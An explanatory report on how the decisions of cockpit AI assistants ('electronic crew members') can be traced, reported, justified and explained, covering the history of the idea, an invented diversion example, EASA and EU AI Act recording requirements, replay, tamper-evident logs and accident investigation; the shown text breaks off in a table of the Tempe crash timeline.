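# Accountability of electronic crew members: how an automated agent's decisions can be traced, reported, justified and explained

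## What is an electronic crew member, and what would it mean to hold one to account?

An electronic crew member is a computer program that shares the work of a human crew in a cockpit, on a ship's bridge or in a control room. It assesses the situation, proposes plans and sometimes carries them out. An autopilot that only holds the altitude its pilot has chosen is not an electronic crew member, because it neither assesses nor plans. Designers of military aircraft were using the name by the late 1980s, and civil aviation and shipping now have close equivalents.

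These programs influence decisions that lives depend on, so pilots, investigators and regulators want to know what the program did, why it did it, whether the decision was right, and who is accountable for the result. Engineers have been discussing these questions for more than thirty years.

### From Star Wars to Cambridge

Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, trace the idea of an electronic crew member to the film *Star Wars*, in which the pilot Luke Skywalker flies with a robot, R2D2, as his teammate. A literal robot was too heavy for a fighter, so engineers began building the robot's intelligence into the aircraft instead, and cockpit designers adopted terms such as "electronic crewmember" and "black box back seater". In 1985 the United States set up the Pilot's Associate, a major programme to build such a crew member, and some of its results later passed to a US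 Army helicopter programme. France had its Copilote Electronique, Britain its Mission Management Aid, and Germany two cockpit assistants, CASSY and CAMA.

In April 1987 speakers from the US Air Force described to two learned societies, in London and in Swansea, how a pilot and an electronic crew member might share the workload. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992) records that both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the pair really made a team, and why anyone needed the pilot at all. Those exchanges led to a workshop in 1988 subtitled "Can They Work Together?". A second followed at Ingolstadt in Germany in September 1990 ("Is the Team Maturing?") and a third at Cambridge in September 1994 ("Can We Trust the Team?").

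The systems shown at Ingolstadt were narrow: an aid for air combat tactics, a program that managed displays, and a planner for ground attack. None of them learned, so participants expected the pilot to adapt to them. One British Tornado pilot arrived sceptical but was persuaded by one possible use. He thought an electronic crew member could save his life by guiding him home when he was low on fuel after a strike.

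Taylor and Reising report that by 1994 the Cambridge organisers wanted to know how much confidence "higher authorities" should have in decisions made by a human and a machine working together, what checks they should place on the team, and whether there were decisions the team should not make at all. There was little dispute over who should be in command. In his keynote address, Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British Ministry of Defence called this the easy issue. He said aircrew had to be in charge because computers could not match human ingenuity when something unexpected happened. The pilots present accepted an electronic crew member on the condition that they were in charge and it did not surprise them. But putting the pilot in charge does not provide a way to check, after the flight, what the program contributed to a decision.

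### Sherwood Jones's question

Brian Sherwood Jones, of BAeSEMA in Glasgow, came closest to that problem in a paper on standards for human-electronic teamwork. He argued that a human-electronic crew is more than the sum of its parts, and that standards written only for software or only for the human operator would miss what was special about it. He complained that work on safety-critical systems concentrated almost entirely on the machine, and was starting to recognise formally "the role of the operator as fall guy for design inadequacies".

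Sherwood Jones's first step was to pick out the systems that raise questions of teamwork and trust. A designer looks at the activity the system will take over, which people are probably doing at present, and asks whether its output would change if operational priorities changed, whether someone has to reconcile uncertain or conflicting data and then act, and whether the people doing the work give reports or explanations to account for what they did. If the answer is yes, the designer has to consider the system in terms of its goals and knowledge as well as its program code. Sherwood Jones therefore treated giving an account as one of the marks of crew work, and a machine that takes over the work is expected to give one too.

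For systems that pass the filter, he borrowed a scheme from the decision researcher John Rohrbaugh that judges how a team reaches a decision rather than the outcome. Of the scheme's four perspectives, the rational one covers whether the aims are clear and whether the team can handle the volume of data in the time it has. The consensual perspective covers cohesion, which means that every member has a say and supports the result. The political perspective covers adaptation and outside interests, including rules of engagement, commanders' priorities and the survival of comrades.

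Accountability falls under the empirical perspective, which covers the management of information and orderly control. Sherwood Jones listed two checks under this perspective, whether the team gets the evidence it needs in time, and whether its way of deciding is "traceable and accountable" and can be "reported, justified and explained". He added that how anyone could hold an electronic crew member accountable was "a long-standing concern".

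He did not resolve it, but he warned that engineers who think in terms of software functions easily overlook what users need to know. He suspected that explanations suited to each level of the command chain might become a major influence on design. A pilot with seconds to spare and a commander reviewing the mission the next day need different accounts of the same decision. Engineers had taken about a quarter of a century to turn pilots' impressions of how an aircraft handles into specifications that a designer could meet, and he thought human-electronic teamwork was still in the first stage of the same process. For the time being, he proposed a checklist for use within ordinary safety management. The famous question is an item for that checklist, and in 1994 there was no method to support it.

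### How the working groups ranked it

After the papers, the participants split into six groups to discuss and rank the open issues. Somebody had already put on the list "How do we de-brief the EC?", along with a doubt about how the machine would cope with the argument in the pub afterwards. (A debrief is the review that a military crew holds after a mission.)

The group that took up this question agreed that designers would have to identify traceable actions that the system could record and the crew could review, and that they "must provide a post-mission method to explain EC actions". Yet the group gave debriefing a low priority. It reasoned that human crews improve their co-ordination over years and still make mistakes, so it was unclear why anyone should hold the machine to a higher standard or expect trust in it to grow any faster. Another group gave debriefing a medium priority. That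 group also called for event logging and analysis when discussing how an authority might certify an electronic crew member for flight and combat, an issue it ranked high. Neither version of the debriefing question is among the 24 high-priority issues in the final table of 41.

The rankings call for caution. Taylor and Reising concede that some reflected the interests of influential individuals, and Sherwood Jones's own group ranked his issue, guidance on design and test procedures, as high without discussing it. Wording also affected the rankings. The group that ranked debriefing low had asked how it could improve communication and trust between pilot and machine, and a hundred uneventful missions may do that as well as a good record. Accountability is separate from trust, since a crew can trust a program that nobody is able to check. An investigator may also need records from a program that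 everybody trusted. This difference may explain why logging found more favour where the discussion turned to certification, which involves an outside authority that can refuse approval.

### What accountability requires

Sherwood Jones used the word "accountable" without defining it, but a definition from public administration fits his purpose. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether the bodies that govern the European Union answer to anyone. He found that the word "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

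Account-giving has three stages. The actor first informs the forum about what happened, and after a failure this usually includes explanations and justifications. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgement. Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information. He deliberately chose the neutral word "consequences". They may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they may be rewards. They can also come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, exposes bad administration but usually cannot compel a remedy, and leaves that to parliament. Aviation divides the work similarly. A safety investigation aims to prevent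 further accidents and assigns no blame, while regulators, employers and courts can impose sanctions.

Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. Bovens treats it as a precondition, since it may give a forum facts, but publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. A program that logs every step of its work meets only this precondition if no one is assigned to read the log.

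An electronic crew member fits part of this scheme easily. The forum could be the captain who queries a proposal in flight, the airline, the safety investigator, the regulator or the court, and the program can supply much of the information needed for an account. It fits the role of actor less easily, because an actor must be under an obligation and have something to lose. Whether a machine can bear blame is disputed, and a pilot, an airline or a manufacturer may have to appear before the forum in its place. In practice, then, holding an electronic crew member to account means that people answer for its conduct and that the program is built so that they can.

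Sherwood Jones's sentence contains four demands that such an arrangement has to meet, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

- A trace is the record that links a decision to the inputs, software version, intermediate steps and human actions behind it.
- A report is a statement of what was done or went wrong, sent to a forum that needs it.
- An explanation is an account of what caused or led to the decision.
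- A justification is an argument that the decision was right, given the rules, the goals and the information available at the time.

The trace comes first in practice because the other three depend on facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement of the same three stages, quotes the scholar Olsen, who similarly says that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". People most often confuse explanation and justification. Bovens's actor owes both, but a decision can be terrible even when its explanation is complete and accurate, or sound even when nobody can explain the process behind it.

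### An invented diversion

In an invented example, an aircraft has to divert with 4,600 kg of fuel on board and engines that burn 60 kg a minute. Airport A is 25 minutes away, so flying there would use 1,500 kg and leave 3,100 kg. Airport B is 45 minutes away, so flying there would use 2,700 kg and leave 1,900 kg.

The electronic crew member proposes B. It has used a 50-minute-old weather report that gives the crosswind (the part of the wind that blows across the runway) at A as 38 knots, above the landing limit of 35. A newer report, already on board, gives the crosswind as 28 knots, which is within the limit, but the program has not used it. The pilot accepts the proposal and lands safely at B.

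Although nothing bad happened, the decision would still need examining under Rohrbaugh's approach, which is based on the process rather than the outcome. The program ruled out the nearer airport using an out-of-date figure, and this added 20 minutes to the flight and used an extra 1,200 kg of fuel. If the aircraft had carried less fuel, the same fault could have been dangerous.

Each of the four demands now requires something different. The trace would have to show both weather reports with their times, which one the program used, the software version, and when the pilot accepted. A record of only the inputs that led to B would omit the most important fact of the flight, that the newer report went unused. An explanation could begin by saying that the program chose B because its figure for the crosswind at A was above the limit. That is true, but to repair the fault an engineer would also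 need to know why the program didn't use the newer report.

People would disagree about the justification. Ruling out A was correct according to the 38-knot report but a mistake according to the 28-knot report. The answer depends on whether "available at the time" includes information that was on board but that the program had not taken into account. Someone might still defend B on other grounds, but that would be a new argument and would not make the program's own argument sound. If the newer report had instead given 40 knots, B would have been the right choice, but the program would have reached it by the same faulty process.

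The flight might not be reported, because the pilot saw a reasonable proposal and a normal landing. The airline and the manufacturer have the most interest in hearing about it, since their other aircraft may carry the same fault, but neither would have any reason to look.

Evidence from the Cambridge workshop suggests that many pilots would have missed the stale figure on the invented flight. J. L. Olson and Richard Lynch studied pilots in an experimental cockpit while other people played the electronic crew member. They found that a pilot who trusts the electronic crew member seldom examines the alternatives to its main recommendation. They considered this mostly a benefit, since it saves time when the workload is high, and distrust could leave a crew without enough time for its tasks.

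### Electronic crew members today

Assistants for this task are under development. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) describes one that helps pilots decide on a new route. It is part of the HAIKU project, whose partners include the aircraft maker Embraer and the avionics firm Thales. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2025), has tested a broader assistant, AIR-DA, which follows the pilot's radio exchanges with air traffic control during taxi and take-off, supports decisions in the cruise, and helps prepare the landing. Test pilots flew three scenarios, each once with the assistant and once without, so that the researchers could see how it changed work in the cockpit and how far the pilots trusted it.

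The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which sets the terms for such systems in Europe, sorts them into levels by the relation between the program and its human user. EASA (2026) set out these levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented flight.

| Level | EASA's description | The diversion assistant at this level |
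|---|---|---|
| 0, non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Compiles weather data in the background for later study |
| 1, augmentation and assistance | Supports a human's information gathering, analysis or decision-making | Proposes B, and the pilot decides |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Sets course for B while the pilot watches and can step in |
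| 3, advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Diverts to B with no pilot on board, or none following the flight |

The invented assistant is at Level 1, where a human makes a decision before the program's output can affect the aircraft. Level 2 is closer to what the designers of the 1980s had in mind. EASA calls this level "human-AI teaming" in the second issue of its Concept Paper, which is guidance meant to prepare for formal rules. It lists managing shared authority as an open challenge, much as the audiences of 1987 did. In the same paper, EASA covers explanations for users during operation under human factors and explanations after the event under software assurance, in effect acknowledging that a pilot and an investigator need different things.

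EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June, covering Level 3 operations, in which the user may be remote or not present at all. It also covers symbolic AI, the techniques based on logic and explicit knowledge that include the knowledge-based systems of the early workshops. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but the agency has so far left the question of accountability largely unanswered. Binding requirements are still being developed. The agency published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the comments it had received by September 2026, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

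People in shipping use the same metaphor. For *Designing the digital crew member*, Nic Gardner interviewed two master mariners, Jaquelyn Burton and John Owen, who advise the Nautical Institute on automation. The article's "digital shipmate" is a single display that draws on many sensors, helps navigators put tasks in order and eases the strain when work is intense. Burton expects deep-sea ships to have unmanned bridges eventually, as they already have unmanned engine rooms.

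Accountability in Bovens's sense requires possible consequences, but the prospect of consequences can stop an account from ever reaching a forum. The two mariners' comments point to this tension. Burton recalled crews who would replay events from the ship's voyage data recorder and discuss among themselves how they had handled them, with little at stake. But Owen said that mariners still do not formally report near misses, and Burton thought they would start only when they no longer feared prosecution or losing their jobs. These are the opinions of two experienced people, not survey findings.

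In aviation, FOR-DEC AI, a recent product from Kairós Aeroespacial, takes up Sherwood Jones's first demand almost word for word. It was among ten finalists that EASA picked from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. The name stands for six steps: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. According to Ryan, the company says that the software should make its reasoning traceable to the crew, and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The company's brochure for investors and partners, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, promises "consistent, auditable decisions" and mentions validation in an A350 simulator, but gives no results.

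Such an orderly sequence would make it easier to see how a proposal came about. On the invented flight, though, the 38-knot crosswind would have appeared under "facts", and every later step would have followed from it correctly. The pilot could have caught the error only if the display had also shown how old the figure was, or that a newer one existed.

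## What must be recorded for its decisions to be traced?

A large airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine settings, control positions and autopilot modes. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the pilots say and hear, and other cockpit sounds. It keeps the last two hours on many aircraft and the last 25 hours on newer large ones in Europe. Investigators can usually establish from the two recorders what the aircraft did, which controls moved and what the crew said about it.

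An electronic crew member can change the course of a flight without moving a control or making a sound. In the invented diversion, the flight data recorder would show the aircraft turning towards airport B, and the voice recorder might capture the pilot reading out that the crosswind at A was above the limit. Neither would show that the program had used an old weather report when a newer one was available. An investigator with only these recordings would probably conclude that the wind had ruled out A and that the crew had chosen well.

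### A log of the diversion

The planner, the part of the program that compares airports, works from a saved copy of the weather, called a snapshot, and does not refresh it when a new report arrives. The log below would show this fault. Its times and details are invented, like the flight.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 13:45:20 | Aircraft receives report W1 | Airport A, observed 13:42, crosswind 38 knots |
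| 14:02:00 | Planner saves weather snapshot | Contains W1 |
| 14:18:05 | Aircraft receives report W2 | Airport A, observed 14:12, crosswind 28 knots |
| 14:32:00 | Planner starts | Software version 4.2, fuel 4,600 kg, snapshot of 14:02 |
| 14:32:04 | Planner rejects A | Crosswind 38 knots (from W1), limit 35 knots |
| 14:32:05 | Planner selects B | 45 minutes, 2,700 kg to burn, 1,900 kg left |
| 14:32:10 | Screen shows proposal | "Divert to B, crosswind at A above limit", with no report time |
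| 14:32:50 | Pilot accepts | Weather page not opened |

A reader can find the mistake only by combining several lines, which show that the planner rejected A because of W1, that W1 dated from 13:42, and that W2 had been on board for almost 14 minutes. The snapshot entry then indicates the likely cause.

If the log held only the data that the planner used, W2 would be missing, yet every remaining line would be accurate and consistent with the others. If the log recorded when the planner loaded each figure but not when the airport observed it, the 38-knot figure would carry the time 14:32:00 and appear current. If the rejection entry read only "A unsuitable", a reader would see both reports but would have to guess which one the planner had relied on.

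The record also needs the software version, so that the airline can tell which of its aircraft share the fault, and the contents of the screen, so that others can judge whether the pilot had a fair chance of catching it. Clock accuracy matters too, though less in this case because the gap between W2's arrival and the planner's start is so wide. If W2 had arrived ten seconds before the planner started, a small disagreement between the clocks of the radio equipment and the planner could have reversed the order of events in the record.

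### What EASA asks designers to record

The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024 for machine-learning systems at Levels 1 and 2, covers recording under post-operations explainability. This is the ability to explain a system's behaviour afterwards from recorded data, and EASA intends it for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EASA expects to need such guidance at every level of AI, with the depth depending mainly on how critical the system is, so an assistant that only makes suggestions would not be exempt.

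Under the central objective, EXP-09, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain how the system behaved in service and how it interacted with its user.

A companion objective, EXP-08, adds the results of three automatic checks. The first compares the system's inputs with its operational design domain, the conditions in which the designer has shown that it works. The second compares its outputs with their performance limits, and the third checks whether its confidence is high enough. On the invented flight, the system could have passed all three. A crosswind of 38 knots is an ordinary value, B was a reachable airport, and the program's confidence could have been high because its calculation was correct for the figure it held. The first check would have caught the fault only if the designer had included a limit on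 the age of weather reports in the domain.

EASA distinguishes three uses for the recorded data. The organisation that uses the system, such as an airline, monitors the safety of its operations. Many airlines already do this with flight data monitoring, in which analysts check data from routine flights for signs of trouble. The company that designed the system watches for departures from expected behaviour, including drift, a gradual change in the inputs away from those assumed in the design. Safety investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Only the investigators' use calls for a crash-protected recorder. One recording system may serve more than one use, and EASA often prefers the AI system to send its data to a separate, dedicated recorder.

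Under EXP-09 the agency lists five "anticipated means of compliance", its early suggestions of how an applicant could meet the objective. The first is that recording should start automatically before or when the system begins operating, continue while it operates, and stop no earlier than the system does. What gets recorded therefore depends on what counts as operating. If the diversion assistant operates only after a pilot asks for a diversion, the recorder could start at 14:32:00 and miss the arrival of both weather reports. If the assistant operates whenever it is collecting weather, the recorder would capture them.

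The second and third means concern monitoring by the airline and the designer. The data should be enough to detect each deviation from expected behaviour, establish its time and severity, and reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The people entitled to the data should get timely and complete access, tools to make it readable, and a way to collect it over long periods for trend analysis. On one flight, the stale report might look like an accident of timing, but if an airline found that the planner had used an old report in 30 of 400 diversions, it would have good reason to suspect the design.

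For accident investigation, the fourth means again requires an accurate sequence of inputs and outputs, along with enough data to identify any unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the accident and to show when communication or co-operation between the system and its user got worse. EASA accepts that showing when communication or co-operation got worse may mean recording more of what people do, including voice communications and images of a user's actions at a workstation. The fifth means covers the survival and recovery of the data. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps data for long periods without power, ways to find it after an accident, and tools to extract data from damaged memory and decode it. None of the five means sets a minimum number of hours.

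Recording what people do as well as what the program does will be sensitive. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems, whose inputs and decision-making nobody can track, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It also wants protection against punitive use of the data that pilots generate. In the log of the diversion, the entry at 14:32:04 concerns the program, but the one at 14:32:50 notes that the pilot did not open the weather page, which could be used in a disciplinary hearing.

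### Inputs and outputs are not the whole decision

EXP-09 covers whatever data an explanation needs, but the means of compliance are narrower. They call for inputs, outputs and interactions with the user, but do not mention internal states such as the options a program considered, the scores it gave them or the stored data it consulted.

An engineer could not tell from a log of inputs and outputs which program was on board the invented flight, because at least three different programs could have produced the same log. One never refreshed its weather snapshot. Another failed to read W2 because of its unusual format and fell back on W1 without a warning. A third read both reports and used the worse crosswind as a precaution. All three reject A and propose B. The first needs a change to how it stores weather, and the second needs a repair to how it reads reports. The third may need no repair,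 because someone could defend its caution.

The record might not even include W2, a report that reached the aircraft but not the planner. If the designer defines "the AI-based system" narrowly as the planner, W2 was not an input, and an applicant could fully follow the fourth means of compliance without recording it. A strict assessor could object, with good reason, that EXP-09 requires whatever is necessary to explain the behaviour, and that the same means also covers unexpected behaviour. But the assessor would have to know in advance that a report could reach the aircraft without reaching the planner.

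Recording every internal state can take a lot of storage and give investigators little they can readily use. Suppose a neural network that interprets camera images computes 10 million intermediate numbers per image, at four bytes each, and processes 20 images a second. Saving them all would take 800 megabytes a second, or 2.88 terabytes an hour, and few of those numbers would mean anything to an investigator without further analysis. A planner's list of airports, with the reason for rejecting each one, takes only a few kilobytes. It seems reasonable to expect designers to record the intermediate steps that a person can read, and to keep enough information to recompute the rest.

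### The rules in late 2026

The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA's proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards binding requirements. It would require organisations to "maintain traceable records to support oversight, investigations, and continuous safety improvement", according to EASA's comments to Halldale. This wording resembles the three uses in the Concept Paper and does not mention internal states. Ryan reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The regulations that EASA lists for amendment include those on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes.

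EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper until 12 August 2026. When it announced the new issue, it did not mention any change to the recording objectives. Those objectives would matter more at Level 3, where there may be no pilot to interview.

The new issue does address another kind of traceability. Engineers can trace each line of conventional software back to a requirement, but they cannot do this with behaviour that a program has learned from data. According to mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for this kind of traceability. An engineer can then show that an output arose under conditions the system was designed for. This is useful for approving a system, but it would have done little for the invented flight, which could have stayed inside the domain throughout.

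Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. The article specifies what to log only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, the designer has to work out which events are relevant.

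Article 12 applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's main aviation safety regulation. When the European Commission makes rules under that regulation for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 12. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. Because the Commission only has to take them into account, the eventual aviation rules could be more detailed than Article 12 or could adapt it considerably. Article 108 as adopted also leaves out Article 19, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so aviation will need its own retention period.

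A further regulation amended both laws in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that it delays the high-risk obligations. For stand-alone systems, these now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Cockpit recorders still depend on aviation's own rules, so that date does not set a deadline for them. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls the amendment to the aviation provisions a "technical correction".

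Standards bodies are working on the detail that Article 12 lacks. The record-keeping chapter of CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), starts with the concept of an event, then covers logging capabilities and how to identify events. The definition of an event would matter a great deal for the diversion, because if an event is something the program does, the arrival of an unused weather report might not count as one.

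### Recorders in cars, robots and software agents

Road vehicles already have a binding rule on recording, though it is narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off and why, when it asks the driver to take over, when it begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detects a collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time, and a reader must be able to identify the software version in use.

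The DSSAD is useful for establishing whether the driver or the system was driving at a given moment, which is often the first thing police, insurers and courts want to know. It does not record what the sensors detected or why the system braked. A similar device on the invented flight might record that the assistant was switched on and that the pilot accepted a proposal at 14:32:50. That record would protect the pilot from a false claim that nobody had consulted the assistant, but it would contain nothing about the weather.

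In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued for a fuller record. Every robot and autonomous system, they proposed, should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal status data so that investigators could find out how and why a machine had caused an accident. They later worked with two colleagues on a draft open standard for social robots, which covers control decisions as well as data from sensors and actuators (the parts that move the robot). The snapshot and the rejection of A in the diversion log are the sort of internal information they had in mind. Their proposal is not law, and the word "relevant" leaves designers to decide what to record, much as Article 12 does.

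Agents built on language models need different records. Such an agent works from a prompt, the text containing its instructions and information, and can call tools, which are other programs that look up data or take actions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that standards could require logs of inputs, outputs, confidence, model identity and version, the data sources consulted, and any tool calls or external actions. If the agent can act through tools, the log must include the order in which it called them, the parameters it sent and the results they returned. The paper adds that people often discover incidents and near misses with AI only when they examine the logs afterwards. The diversion would be such a case, because the landing was normal.

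If a language-model agent had proposed airport B, an investigator would need the exact prompt. Agents often shorten or summarise earlier material to fit the model's text limit, and a summary might have dropped W2. An investigator who had only a log of the original documents could then wrongly conclude that the model had seen the newer report. The investigator would need the tool records just as much. The agent might have asked for "latest weather at A" and received W1 from a store of old results. The fault would then lie in the tool, and replacing the model would not fix it. The log should also include the model's own written reasoning, although it may not be reliable.

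### Running the decision again

If a log cannot hold every intermediate step, engineers may be able to recreate the missing ones by replay, which means running the same program again on the recorded data. In principle the result depends on four things:

decision = f(software version, starting state, inputs in order, random numbers)

If all four are the same and the program is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing under the same conditions, the second run will repeat the first run's steps. Engineers can then pause it and inspect values that nobody saved during the flight. For programs that make random choices, the log should include the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of apparently random numbers.

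The log alone shows only that the planner cited the old report, W1. Replay can also show whether that report changed the decision. An engineer can run the diversion once with the original snapshot and again with W2 in place of W1. If the program proposes B the first time and A the second, the old report made the difference.

A replay can fail if any part of the record is missing. A program that keeps learning in service may have changed since it made the decision. EASA's proposal would help, because the agency told Halldale that it would not allow learning during operations in certified environments. Updates would go through a controlled and documented process, so each version should remain identifiable, though somebody still has to keep a working copy. The starting state must also be recorded, and it is easier to forget. If the engineer starts the planner with an empty weather store, it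 will fetch the newest report, propose A, and appear to have no fault. For a language-model agent, the record must also include the replies from its tools, since a weather service will return today's weather unless the replay uses the recorded reply.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random choice is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with random choice off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (short pieces of text). Then 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

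He and his colleagues traced the differences to rounding. Computers round their results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that handles requests from many users in batches may change the order of its calculations when the batch size changes, and the tiny difference that results occasionally changes the next token. Knowing the random seed does not help, because the variation does not come from the random numbers. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

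That loss of speed may be worth accepting for a safety-critical agent. If the slowdown is not accepted, an investigator could run the agent 100 times with W1 and 100 times with W2 and compare how often it proposed B. A large difference would be good evidence that the agent was sensitive to the old report. It would not prove what happened inside the agent on the day, so the original log would still be needed.

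### Protecting the log

A log is weak evidence if the people whose conduct is in question can rewrite it. A common safeguard is the hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different code. Each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)

If someone deletes the arrival of W2, the third entry in the diversion log, the codes for all later entries no longer match. Anyone who kept the original final code can detect the change without having kept the whole log.

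A person with full control of the log can still delete W2 and recalculate every later code, so someone outside the airline needs a copy of the latest code soon after the event. The aircraft could send this copy by data link. The chain also cannot reveal that an entry was never made. If the designer chose not to log unused reports, W2 will be missing even though all the codes match.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own tamper-evident record to a logbook that the crew write themselves. The record may be honest and careful, but trusting it means trusting the operator's own system. People trust a flight recorder largely because a manufacturer built and sealed it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes a similar safeguard for the agent's log, in which a protected hardware component that the operator did not create measures the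 system that writes the log. The hardware maker vouches for the component, and an independent party checks the result. The log must still record what the agent's actions meant, such as who authorised them and for what purpose. On the invented flight, this arrangement could show that genuine version 4.2 had written the log, but not that the program had decided well, since genuine version 4.2 also used the old report.

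### From the log back to the design

The log links the diversion to a snapshot that the planner saved at 14:02 and did not refresh. The log does not show why the planner worked that way, because people made that choice long before the flight. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that the trace should include records of this earlier stage. In his account, traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behavior. He derived requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools developers have, and found gaps.

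Kroll's version is more demanding than the recording objectives in EASA's paper, but aviation is better placed to meet it than most industries because manufacturers already keep requirements, test results and records of changes for certification. However, they often lack a link from an entry in an operational log to the design decision behind it. One reason to include the software version in every log is that it provides the first part of that link.

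On the invented flight, the change records for version 4.2 might show that an engineer had limited weather updates to reduce data-link traffic. At the time, the planner only estimated fuel for the planned route, so an old crosswind figure did no harm. They might also show that a later team added diversion planning, reused the same weather snapshot, and never tested what happened when a report arrived after the planner had saved it. An investigator could then ask the second team why nobody had tested that case.

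## What can investigators reconstruct after an accident?

In the invented diversion, one log held both weather reports, the planner's steps and the pilot's reply. Investigators of real accidents usually start with several partial recordings, made by different devices for different purposes. Three official investigations, one of a test car in Arizona and two of Airbus A330s, show what investigators can and cannot recover from such recordings.

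### How investigators work

The first job is to put the recordings on one timescale, since separate devices often keep separate clocks. Suppose the planner's log on the invented flight puts the proposal at 14:32:10, while the voice recorder has the chime that came with it at 14:32:13. The voice recorder's clock is then three seconds ahead, and another shared sound later in the flight would reveal whether the gap is growing. After Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, French investigators lined up its two recorders in this way. They used the alarms that had sounded during the flight, the stall warning above all. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), there were enough alarms to match the recordings to within about a tenth of a second. (The BEA is France's civil aviation safety investigation authority.)

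Investigators then merge everything into a single sequence, but some entries have no reliable time. The guidance computers recovered from the Air France wreck held failure messages without accurate times, which the BEA dated by comparing them with the flight data and voice recordings. Copying the data can also go wrong. The first download of the voice recorder produced tracks that were a few dozen seconds too short and had the crash somewhere before the end. The markers for where the recording started and stopped were inconsistent, so investigators read the memory chips one by one and put the pieces back in order.

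A complete sequence of events does not establish which events caused others. Investigators test causes by replay, and when they cannot rerun the real system, as with an aircraft in flight, they use a model that reproduces the recording. The BEA did this with the A330's movements and found that the pilot's inputs were the main cause of its climb. Without them, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its altitude would have changed little. The model was valid only within the range of conditions that test pilots had flown, so the simulation covered only 54 seconds and ended as the aircraft was nearing a stall.

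Finally, investigators state what they cannot determine from the evidence. They may give a range instead of a single figure, or list several possible causes and say which ones they consider unlikely.

### Tempe: what the car took the pedestrian for

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the system's data and a playback of what its sensors had detected. Investigators used this material to draw up a timeline, and the table below gives its main entries.

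| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar makes the first detection; car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
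| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
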